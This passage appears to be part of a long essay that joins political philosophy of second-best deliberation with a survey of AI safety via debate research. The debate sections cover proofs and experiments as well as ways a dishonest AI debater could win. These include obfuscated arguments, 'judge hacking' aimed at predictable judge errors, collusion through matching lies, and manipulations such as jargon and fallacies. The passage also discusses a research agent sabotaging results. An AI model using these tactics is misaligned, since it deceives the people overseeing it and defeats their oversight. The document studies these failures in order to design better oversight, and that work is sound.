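None of this shows that moving closer to an ideal is usually a mistake. Hammerton and Patra complain that philosophers often read the theorem of second best that way, although it covers only smooth relationships between continuous quantities that interact. Someone with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should use the ankle rub even when the shop has no eye drops, because each remedy works without the other. Schwarz finds it plausible that if we describe an ideal as a list of basic goods whose values add up, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends the theorem from economics to moral and political principles. *Assessing Ideal Theories* still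 allows that ideals can be appropriate targets for reform.

Mirroring is therefore safest where a panel's defects do not interact, and several of this panel's defects do. Extra documents help a careful reader, but a hurried reader may miss a warning that would have stood out in a shorter file. Even information that takes no time to read can mislead. *The Epistemology of Second Best* argues that whether more knowledge improves a decision depends on how close the decision-maker is to full knowledge. For example, a panel member who learns that the model passed forty safety tests, but not that the tests were easy, may judge worse despite knowing more.

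Hammerton and Patra do defend resemblance as a rule of thumb. If nobody knows how a procedure's features combine, its similarity to a good model can be reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that it is good. This supports equal rules for the two debaters when the conveners don't know which way their panel errs, but much less so when they know that one side has an advantage.

### Answering one distortion with another

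Estlund rejects mirroring for most of political life, but he still uses the ideal as a template. People can compare an actual discussion with it to find where the discussion deviates. They should then ask how each deviation affects the result and whether something else could offset that effect. The remedy may take the discussion even further from the ideal.

Estlund's reason is that many duties depend on what other people do. Americans have a duty to drive on the right only while most others do, and a person who never interrupts in a meeting where everybody else does may go unheard. Estlund thinks civility in politics works the same way. Part of its purpose is to let the better reasons prevail. When money or power already favours one side, polite argument may no longer serve that purpose, and a disruptive protest on behalf of the other side may serve it better.

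These countervailing deviations are meant only to make the discussion tend towards the results an ideal one would have reached, not to restore the ideal itself. Estlund compares them to answering a gun at one's head by pointing a gun back. The threat then distorts the conversation less, but two armed people are still not exchanging reasons freely.

Estlund builds on Herbert Marcuse, a social theorist who thought that the owners of productive capital had too much control over public discussion and that private citizens were sometimes justified in suppressing the views this control favoured. Estlund would rather strengthen the weaker side than silence the stronger one. On the panel, that would mean giving extra words to the debater who opposes release instead of cutting its rival's.

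He allows these wider means only to people whose views are not getting a fair hearing, and only as a remedy, not to pursue selfish aims as far as they can. They may not suppress a message so thoroughly that the public never hears of it.

Estlund makes an exception for formal settings such as courts and legislatures, where he accepts a narrow version of mirroring. In his example, rich farm groups have won over many legislators with campaign money. Opponents of the subsidies may not answer by playing recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle whenever a supporter speaks in the assembly, although they may do so outside. He gives several reasons:

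- People who find the assembly's rules too restrictive can take their message elsewhere.
- It is fairly clear where the assembly begins and ends, so everyone knows when its rules apply.
- The assembly takes up only a small part of life.
- Its members are few and visible, and the public can punish those who behave badly.

Estlund's reasons apply to a release panel only if people outside can see what it is doing, even though its twelve members, agenda and binding vote make it look like a formal setting. If the panel meets in private and publishes nothing until the vote, critics cannot answer the company's case elsewhere, and the public cannot tell which members behaved badly. Two days may be too short for an outside response even if the transcript is public from the start. An AI debater has no seat to lose, so public disapproval can affect only the company that supplied it.

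Even for a fully public panel, the exception is limited. Estlund endorses mirroring in formal settings "at least with respect to standards of civility", provided that things have not gone too badly wrong. This gives members good reason to argue honestly and let one another finish, but it leaves open whether conveners may write unequal rules in advance to offset an advantage they have found. Such rules need not involve disruption, and everyone can know them before the debate begins.

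### A handicap for the developer

An invented example shows what unequal rules can achieve. Let E be the net strength of the evidence that a model is unsafe, so a positive E supports blocking the release and a negative E supports allowing it. Let A be the developer's advantage in persuasion, measured on the same scale. The panel blocks the release if E − A is above zero.

Suppose E = 1.0 and A = 1.5. Then E − A is −0.5, so under equal rules the panel releases an unsafe model. The conveners respond with a handicap of 1.5 against the developer, perhaps by requiring more votes for release or by giving the opposing debater the last word. The panel now blocks the release if E − A + 1.5 is above zero. The total is 1.0, so it blocks the unsafe model. It will also judge every other model correctly as long as A stays at 1.5.

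But the conveners may have misjudged the advantage. If A is really 0.3, the same handicap makes the panel block every model with E above −1.2, including those with E between −1.2 and 0, which the evidence favours releasing.

| Developer's real advantage | Handicap | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | Releases unsafe models with E between 0 and 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 0.3 | None | Releases unsafe models with E between 0 and 0.3 |
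| 0.3 | 1.5 | Blocks acceptable models with E between −1.2 and 0 |

With a handicap of H, the panel makes the wrong decision when E lies between 0 and A − H. If models are spread evenly along the scale and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a handicap leads to better decisions than equal rules if it is less than twice the developer's real advantage, A. A handicap of 1.5 therefore improves decisions if A is above 0.75 and makes them worse if A is below 0.75.

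So the conveners need only a rough idea of the distortion. If they think 1.5 and 0.3 are equally likely values of A, the range of mistakes averages 0.6 wide with the handicap, compared with 0.9 under equal rules. Even when A is 0.3, the handicap is worth having if releasing an unsafe model is more than four times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. Misjudging the direction of the distortion is worse than misjudging its size. If the panel already distrusts the company, so that A is −0.5, the handicap adds to that bias, and the panel blocks every model with E above −2.0.

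### Who can estimate the advantage

A reader commenting on *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* argues that nobody can adjust a procedure for differences in power without first deciding who is right. If the powerful side also has the better case, tilting the rules against it makes the result worse. Another commenter replies that people might accept a greater risk of a wrong answer to encourage those who normally lack the confidence to speak.

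The handicap example suggests a more direct answer. The conveners need to estimate A, and they can do so without knowing E for the model under review. For instance, they could ask several panels to judge older models whose safety records are now well known, with the developer's debater arguing for release in half the trials and against it in the rest. If verdicts shift towards whichever side that debater takes, the size of the shift is evidence of its advantage.

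Such trials would not fully answer the objection. A debater may be more persuasive about a new kind of model than about an old one. The release decision also depends on how much risk the public should bear, and the conveners have no answer key for that question. When the developer's debater persuades a member that the benefits justify a small risk, it may have manipulated her or given her a good argument. To count the change in her view as part of A, somebody has to judge how far the argument should have moved her, and that judgment is part of the dispute the panel was meant to settle. Estlund attributes a similar worry to Habermas, who says that philosophers cannot credibly claim to know what an ideal discussion would conclude if no actual discussion takes place. The conclusion depends more on the philosopher's own perspective the further the real discussion falls short of the ideal.

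The developer probably knows the most about its debaters, but it profits from a low estimate of A. Its competitors and fiercest critics may gain from a high one. The panel's members are poorly placed to estimate A, because people misled by a persuasive speaker usually think the evidence convinced them. An outside body with no stake in the release would be the best choice, provided it can test the debaters itself and publishes its method and estimate before it knows which model the panel will consider. Publishing the estimate early makes it harder to choose a handicap that produces a particular verdict.

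Some distortions are much easier to measure. *Deliberation Before the Revolution* (Fung, 2005) describes how Oregon consulted residents in 1990 about which medical treatments its public health plan should cover. In 46 meetings, 1,003 people discussed their priorities using briefing materials. Seventy per cent worked in health care or mental health, and only 9.4 per cent had no medical insurance, although the plan was meant to extend coverage to the poor. The organisers could have found this bias by counting participants, and Fung suggests correcting it through random selection or targeted recruitment. Conveners can correct a panel's membership in the same way without estimating how persuasive anyone is.

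### Pressure from outside the panel

A resident who objects to the panel may have no say in its rules. In a passage Fung quotes at length, the political theorist Iris Marion Young described an activist who would advise the resident not to join such a process. The activist thinks structural inequality affects both procedures and outcomes, so discussions that appear to follow the norms of deliberation usually favour the powerful. The activist therefore argues that people who care about justice should spend most of their effort on criticism and opposition, not on seeking agreement with those who benefit from the existing arrangement. This challenge applies to a well-run panel as much as to a careless one, since equal speaking times and polite members may make a company's decision look fairer than it is.

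Fung thinks that deliberation and activism conflict less than Young's passage suggests. Someone who keeps to persuasion when nobody else will listen is a "political fool", in his view, but someone who abandons every norm because conditions are bad has stopped being guided by the ideal. He models his alternative on civil disobedience, in which people break a law reluctantly and out of respect for justice, and he gives four principles. Applied to the resident, they would work roughly like this:

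1. Fidelity: she believes that deliberation generally improves decisions, though evidence could change her mind, and she tolerates some bad results. She wants to reform existing institutions, not overthrow them.
2. Charity: she assumes that the company is willing to deliberate in good faith until it proves otherwise.
3. Exhaustion: she makes a reasonable effort to persuade before she uses pressure. She might ask for independent debaters or for a staged release to appear on the agenda.
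4. Proportionality: she matches the pressure to how far the company rejects deliberation. If the panel lacks poorer users only because they could not afford to attend, she helps some of them to take part. If the company promises to listen and then ignores what it hears, she may organise demonstrations or seek press attention. Civil disobedience is for cases of deep resistance and substantial injustice, after milder pressure has failed.

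Fung's main example is the 2001 occupation of Harvard's administrative offices, when students and workers demanded that the university pay all its workers a living wage of $10.25 an hour. Harvard's president objected that coercion had no place in a university devoted to discussion. But the committee that had studied wages consisted of three administrators and five professors, all chosen by the president. It heard testimony from students and hourly workers but included none as members. The protesters said they had tried dozens of meetings first. After 21 days, Harvard agreed to a new committee of ten professors, four students, three union members and two senior administrators. The earlier committee had called Harvard's pay fair and competitive, but the new one found that its practices for lower-paid workers fell short of the university's own goals.

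The case shows that pressure can lead to a more inclusive discussion. It is weaker evidence that the pressure improved the decision, since changing the committee's members would probably change its findings whichever committee was right. Fung also concedes that the protesters mainly wanted higher wages, not better deliberation. His principles give the resident a sensible order in which to act. But proportionality has the same difficulty as the handicap, because she must estimate how unwilling the company is and has a stake in the answer.

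Countervailing deviations may escalate because each side can easily overestimate how unfairly the other is behaving. Estlund replies that civil disobedience also risks retaliation, and that few people think this rules it out in every case. People have to weigh the risk each time. That is a reasonable defence of an occasional protest, but it is less reassuring for a panel that meets every few months with the same company. If the company responds to a handicap of 1.5 by training its debater until A rises from 1.5 to 3.0, a model with E = 1.0 again scores −0.5 and goes on sale. The conveners can raise the handicap, and the company can train the debater further. It would be better for an outside body to supply both debaters than to repeat this cycle, although the conveners would still need to check the new debaters for advantages of their own.

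The company may refuse such an arrangement unless somebody imposes consequences for refusing. Cohen himself stressed this in a 2009 essay, in a passage that *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* quotes. He notes that firms that can move their investment at almost no cost are unlikely to accept reasoned deliberation with their workers about labour standards, and thinks threats are sometimes necessary against people who will not reason in good faith. He denies that this turns deliberation into bargaining, just as a mathematician's need for an espresso before she can concentrate on a proof does not reduce the proof to an effect of caffeine.

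One commenter objects that caffeine cannot bias a proof, whereas fear of punishment can bias a political judgment. The objection is strongest when the people judging are the ones being threatened. If a boycott makes the company accept independent debaters before the panel meets, the twelve members are still free to vote either way. They are not free to do so if someone threatens to publish the home addresses of anyone who votes for release.

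## The debate protocol and what its guarantee assumes

The panel's authority depends partly on how often it reaches the right answer, so we need a reason to think that reading an argument between two AI systems would help. Computer scientists have offered one, and unlike most defences of deliberation, it comes with a proof. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes on the points that matter. Debate is therefore another ideal procedure, but its conditions are easier to list than Cohen's because they had to be written down for the proof.

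### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the protocol as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Computer scientists usually call the two debaters Alice and Bob. A debate goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive a question, such as where someone should go on vacation.
2. Each states an answer. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali.
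3. They take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali.
4. Each statement responds to the one before, so the dispute narrows. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a point that the judge can settle alone, or until they run out of turns.
5. The judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
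6. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February, because a debate follows only one path through the enormous tree of possible arguments and replies about a question. That path can stand in for the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each will have chosen its best available objection. If Bob's best objection to Alaska fails, his weaker ones would presumably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate two professionals' moves can still count the score at the end and learn which player is probably better.

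The debate protocol works only if debaters may not change their answers. If Alice first answers Alaska, then switches to Hawaii in response to Bali, she loses, because Bali was enough to rebut Alaska. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of games when the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, but only 74.4 per cent when the liar could adapt its answer.

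The release panel's use of debate differs from Irving and colleagues' in two ways. Their debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood, whereas the panel's debaters must take opposite sides. They also meant debate mainly for training. Once a system has learned to win debates, its users can take its opening answer without holding a debate. Training can still work if some of its thousands of verdicts are wrong, but the panel has only one debate about one model.

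In both uses, debate relies on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. They do prove that a weak judge can decide surprisingly hard questions if the debaters play perfectly.

### Why a second debater helps

The proof replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat such programs as reasonably fast.

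If one all-powerful adviser gives this judge an answer and evidence for it, the judge can decide the problems in a class called NP, whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check. A sudoku, for example, can take hours to solve and a minute to check. But many true claims have no short evidence of this kind. To show that the first player can force a win in a long board game, a single adviser would have to cover every reply the second player might make. If a rival adviser chooses the replies, the judge only has to watch one game.

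In symbols, let H(q, x) = 1 mean that the judge accepts evidence x on question q. With one adviser, the answer is yes if

∃x: H(q, x) = 1,

or in words, if some x convinces the judge. With an opponent who replies y, the answer is yes if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

so there must be an x that convinces the judge whatever the opponent says. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

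Their example is counting prime numbers. To take a small case, there are 97 primes from 1 to 512, but suppose Alice claims there are 98. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 98, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in turn, and so on:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 512 | 98 | 97 |
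| 257 to 512 | 44 | 43 |
| 257 to 384 | 23 | 22 |
| 321 to 384 | 11 | 10 |
| 321 to 352 | 5 | 4 |
| 337 to 352 | 4 | 3 |
| 337 to 344 | 2 | 1 |
| 341 to 344 | 1 | 0 |
| 341 to 342 | 1 | 0 |
| 341 | 1 | 0 |

After nine splits, Alice has to claim that 341 is prime. The judge finds that 341 is 11 × 31, so Alice loses. The judge has done some addition and checked one number. If the range ran up to 2^100, there would be more than 10^30 numbers to check, but the debate would need only 100 splits. Since Bob can always expose a false count, Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

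Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But the theorem suggests that, if its conditions hold, debate can establish more than the judge could alone.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers only optimal play. If Bob cannot tell which half of Alice's count is false, she can win with a false total. A much stronger Alice can also tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same system, which makes the debaters equally strong but not optimal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) expects stronger debaters to win even from the worse side of a question, as strong Go players do from worse positions. A losing debater may also complicate the dispute on purpose, because confusing the judge improves its chances. Training might not lead to good play either.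 Two systems might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then start lying successfully again.

The rewards must also be strictly opposed, because debaters that can both gain from the same verdict have a reason to collude. Rewarding both whenever both are honest would give them that reason. The trainers have no independent test of honesty (if they had one, they would hardly need debate), so the two systems could earn the reward by telling matching lies. The release panel cannot tell from the transcript whether the company trained the debater that opposes release to win or only to look as if it were trying to.

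The judge need not understand the whole dispute but must be right about the point where it ends. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge has to check one inference between statements full of unfamiliar words. They leave open whether people can do this reliably. A judge can fail even when the debate goes well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 failed debates about logic puzzles and traced 11 of them to the AI judge's own logical errors, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw. A debater might also try to manipulate, bribe or threaten the judge instead of informing it.

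Debate theory also assumes that the question has a determinate answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats every yes-or-no question as a function that assigns one correct answer to each input, and human judgment as an "oracle" that returns a 0 or a 1. But if the debate about the new model narrows to whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious harm is acceptable in return for its benefits, there is no determinate answer, and the verdict mainly reflects the judge's attitude to risk. Vague wording causes problems in factual disputes too, because a debater can choose whichever reading of the question suits its answer. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission, but debaters will always claim ignorance if the claim is too easy to defend.

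Finally, the judge needs access to genuine evidence. In Irving's image experiments, debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. The release panel lacks this protection if the company can edit its own test logs, because even a perfect opposing debater cannot expose an edit it cannot detect. An outside body that ran its own tests might therefore help the panel more than a better debater would.

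### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half is false. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can make an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither debater can find the false step.

For example, suppose a library of a million software files contains one hidden back door, and Alice claims it contains none. She divides the files into 1,000 batches of 1,000 and declares every batch clean. Bob has good general reasons to think there is a back door somewhere, but he doesn't know where. If he challenges a batch at random and then a file within it, he has one chance in a million of finding the back door. The judge will almost certainly see him challenge a clean file, and Alice will win, even if she doesn't know where the back door is either.

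Bob could complain that Alice's argument is obfuscated, but a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long argument that is sound, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. No long argument can succeed if the judge sides with whoever complains, and obfuscated arguments will succeed along with sound ones if the judge sides with whoever made the argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) offers a partial solution for questions that people could in principle answer by following a fixed procedure, with human judgment at some steps. One example is a review of 1,000 medical studies that asks the same questions about each one. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Bob also carries it out and points to a step where she went wrong. The judge checks only that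 step.

Bob can find the error because he has done the same work as Alice. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater need only a reasonable amount of computation. A dishonest debater gains no advantage even from exponentially more computation, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). During training, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step, and a real person answers only when the judge asks. The number of human judgments can therefore stay fixed as the procedure gets longer.

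The guarantee assumes that a suitable procedure exists and that an honest debater can carry out all of it. This is reasonable for reviewing 1,000 studies with a standard checklist. It is much less reasonable when an AI system has noticed a danger in a model's behaviour through a pattern that it cannot break into steps for a person to check.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the two debaters different roles. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator says how likely each one is to be true, without having to know which ones are false. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim.

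In the back-door example, the estimator might give each batch a 99.9 per cent chance of being clean. No single batch looks suspicious, but if the batches are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are clean is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Alice's argument no longer establishes her conclusion, even though nobody has found the flaw.

This protocol also has a drawback, which the same numbers illustrate. If the estimate for each batch rises from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the chance that the whole library is clean rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Hardly anyone could tell those two estimates apart for a single batch, yet the conclusion depends on the difference. The protocol's guarantee therefore assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates for its smaller claims. Some true claims may have no such argument, in which case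 the prover cannot establish them.

Stability is easier to achieve when many independent pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, but independence is hard to verify. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, constructs a case in which stability fails because evidence that looks independent is correlated. The panel could easily face this problem. If one team wrote all forty safety tests that the model passed, the tests may all miss the same flaws, and forty passes may be little better evidence than one.

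Researchers also have less practical experience with these protocols than with the original. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that two well-known sets of debate experiments from 2024 used protocols similar to Irving's rather than the newer probabilistic ones.

### How little the judge has to read

The panel has only two days, so it matters how much of a debate its members must examine. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits, counted across the question and transcript, that a judge can inspect and still be sure of deciding correctly.

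The protocol's main technique is cross-examination. Suppose that a circuit of m simple logic gates, each with two inputs, could compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs or accepts her calculation. The judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, of which log₂ m give the location of the gate Bob names and three give its output and two inputs. That is 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 33 for one with a billion.

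The technique also works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would have to do a long calculation on the transcript, Alice can write it out and let Bob look for a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. It cannot grow more slowly if the answer depends on every bit of the question, and letting the judge check bits at random hardly reduces the number.

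A question a million bits long needs at least about 20 queries if every bit matters. The paper concludes that 20 is enough however complex the problem is, but by its own formula, a problem that takes a circuit of 10^12 gates could need up to 43. That is still very few, and on these numbers two days would be plenty.

However, the theorem measures the judge's work by the number of bits read, which doesn't show how much time a human judge would need. A panel member could take an hour to decide whether one paragraph of a safety report is misleading. Alice's transcript may also be as long as the whole calculation, and the proof assumes Bob has unlimited computing power to search it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power, for real language models, or when the judge has to consult human values.

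The judge's efficiency also makes mistakes more serious. When a verdict depends on one gate among a billion, a judge who misreads that gate gets the whole question wrong.

### A judge who is wrong one time in a hundred

If debates ended at random points, a judge who errs on 1 per cent of the possible final points would misjudge 1 per cent of debates. But debaters influence where a debate ends. In the prime-counting example, Alice decided at each split which half would contain her extra prime, and Bob had to follow her. So she was able to end the debate at 341, even though Bob played perfectly.

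A judge in a hurry might use a quick test instead of looking for divisors. The test divides 2^(n−1) by n and calls n prime if the remainder is 1. Every odd prime passes, and 341 is the smallest composite number that also passes. Alice therefore wins every time with 341, even though this judge is right about every other odd number up to 512.

Suppose a dishonest debater can steer towards any of 100 final points, and the judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging each. The chance that the judge is right about all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the debater has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one misjudged point to aim for. With 500 points, that chance is over 99 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent with 100 points would require the judge to err on only about one point in 2,000.

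These figures assume that the debater can predict the judge's mistakes and that the mistakes favour its side, so they overstate the danger from a debater that knows little about the judge. But training rewards debaters for finding a judge's weak spots, whether or not anyone intends this.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call the exploitation of such weak spots "judge hacking". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris and his co-authors show how systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average. A score of 99 per cent on randomly chosen test questions therefore doesn't show that a panel member would be reliable on those claims.

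Voudouris and his co-authors suggest that juries could reduce the risk if their members are diverse. The table below supports this and shows why diversity matters so much. It assumes that every judge errs on 1 per cent of points, the majority decides, and the debater again has 100 points to choose from.

| Jury | Chance that at least one point fools the majority |
|---|---|
| One judge | 63% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 3% |
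| Three judges who share half their errors | 40% |
| Seven judges who share half their errors | 39% |
| Any number of judges who share all their errors | 63% |

Three independent judges are much better than one, because a debater needs a point that fools at least two of them. But if the judges share half of their errors, the debater can target those errors, and adding four more judges makes almost no difference.

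The errors of AI judges seem to have a correlation far above 0.5, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this correlation in juries made up of copies of a single model. On one benchmark it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for juries of MiniMax models. A standard formula from survey statistics treats n jurors with correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twelve jurors would therefore be equivalent to about 1.05 independent jurors at a correlation of 0.95, and 1.4 at 0.7. Juries that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. These jurors were not judging debates, but there is no obvious reason why a debate would make their errors less alike.

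A jury of people may be more varied, but only if its members make different mistakes, not merely if they differ in age or background. Someone choosing a release panel would ideally test candidates on arguments designed to deceive them, then pick people who fall for different ones.

Designers can also make the protocol itself more tolerant of error, at least in part. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, treats a debate as a shortcut through a huge tree of reasoning, with human judgments at the tips of its branches. Designers can change when the tree calls for a human judgment, whether it includes counterarguments, and how the judges are trained. In the prime-counting debate, for instance, they might require the judge to apply two different tests to the last number. Looking for divisors as well would have shown that 341 is not prime.

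### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to rule out sabotage, such as the agent deliberately producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate so that it learns to be honest, and the argument makes four claims:

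1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The second claim relies on most of the theory above. Debate has to give the agent an accurate signal about which answers are right, so the protocol needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, and people must judge the final points well. The first claim needs an "exploration guarantee", some assurance that the agent tried a wide enough range of strategies in training. Otherwise the agent might never have tried certain honest arguments, so training could not have rewarded them. Buhl and colleagues call their work a sketch in its title, and they present these gaps as research problems.

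The third claim depends on continuing to train the agent during use, so that any drift towards dishonesty gets corrected. The fourth claim is necessary because correction takes time. The online summary, also called *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, limits this part of the argument to "low-stakes contexts", where no single error is a disaster. A research agent whose results other people will check may qualify, but a model that the panel releases to millions of users may not, especially if one error could cause irreversible harm.

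If researchers closed every gap and extended the argument to public releases, they would have shown that the system is mostly honest. If the panel then asked it how likely the new model was to cause serious harm, it might truthfully answer one in 10,000. The resident could believe that figure and still ask why twelve strangers may decide that she must bear that risk.

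## How human and AI judges decide after a debate

Any answer to the resident depends partly on evidence. On Estlund's view, twelve strangers can have authority over her only if panels like theirs tend to decide better than chance, and theorems about perfect debaters don't show that they do. Researchers have therefore shown people AI debates about questions with known answers and counted how often those people picked the right side.

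Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy imitates ordinary training on human feedback, where people rate an AI system's answer without hearing from an opponent.

### Human judges

Most of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 used short stories. In the set-up described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. According to Carro and colleagues' history, debates of one or two turns did not help people in 2022, but in 2023 Julian Michael and co-authors found that debate beat consultancy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that this result held for skilled human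 debaters but not for GPT-4. In 2024 Akbir Khan and co-authors found gains with AI debaters too, and larger gains when they selected for persuasiveness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) claimed the first such gain from training models to debate.

Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the story, so some of that advantage probably came from debaters finding the relevant passage. A judge who has never seen a story also has no opinion about it, but members of a release panel will already have opinions about AI companies.

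Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with strong opinions about COVID-19: 34 who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. They asked the judges whether specific claims about the disease were true. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one.

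Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as 3D bioprinting and quantum computers, and collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. Each judge first chose which of two general statements was true, for example about whether anyone has built a working quantum computer. The judge then chose between two more specific claims and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, the judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Because Carro and colleagues recorded people's beliefs beforehand, they could separate the debate's effect from what people already knew.

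| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy in both studies, and consultancy did not. But the 16-point gain in the third row calls for caution because it comes from 92 judges who happened to start well below 50 per cent. Two other groups in the same study also read debates and answered before they talked to anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one group of 127 people, and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the other, of 105. Across all three groups, the number of correct answers rose from 157 out of 324 (48.5 per cent) before reading to 190 (58.6 per cent) afterwards. If the judges' errors are independent, the margin of error on the second figure is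 about five points either way, so people who read these debates did better than chance, but not by much.

The average also does not show the results for the 45 of 92 judges who started with a false general belief about their topic. Their accuracy rose substantially with debate, from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, but more than half were still wrong. COVID sceptics were more accurate, going from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate, almost the same gain as people who accepted the consensus. They also improved with consultancy, so debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics may be due to chance.

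Debate seems especially good at keeping judges from abandoning a right answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 4 per cent of judges switched from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 23 per cent after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found that judges who started out right kept their answer only 49 per cent of the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 in Carro and colleagues' experiment, while their accuracy fell slightly.

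Even after a debate, a judge's confidence is only a rough guide to whether the judge is right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. Carro and colleagues' results for confident judgments are more encouraging. When judges gave a confidence of at least 85 after a debate, they were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgments were that confident.

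### Arguments that win for other reasons

The debaters in those experiments argued to persuade, but nobody had told them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested such exploitation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. For each of four detective stories, they had two AI debaters accuse different suspects, one of whom was guilty. They then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four manipulations: exploiting people's attachment to the first information they hear, committing logical fallacies, using jargon, or saying more. Each of the 369 participants judged one of 68 debates, 64 of which were manipulated.

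The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Since either side could use them, the gap between a debate in which the truthful side manipulates and one in which its opponent does is about 17 points. The estimates for the four individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so a panel could not tell which one it most needed to guard against.

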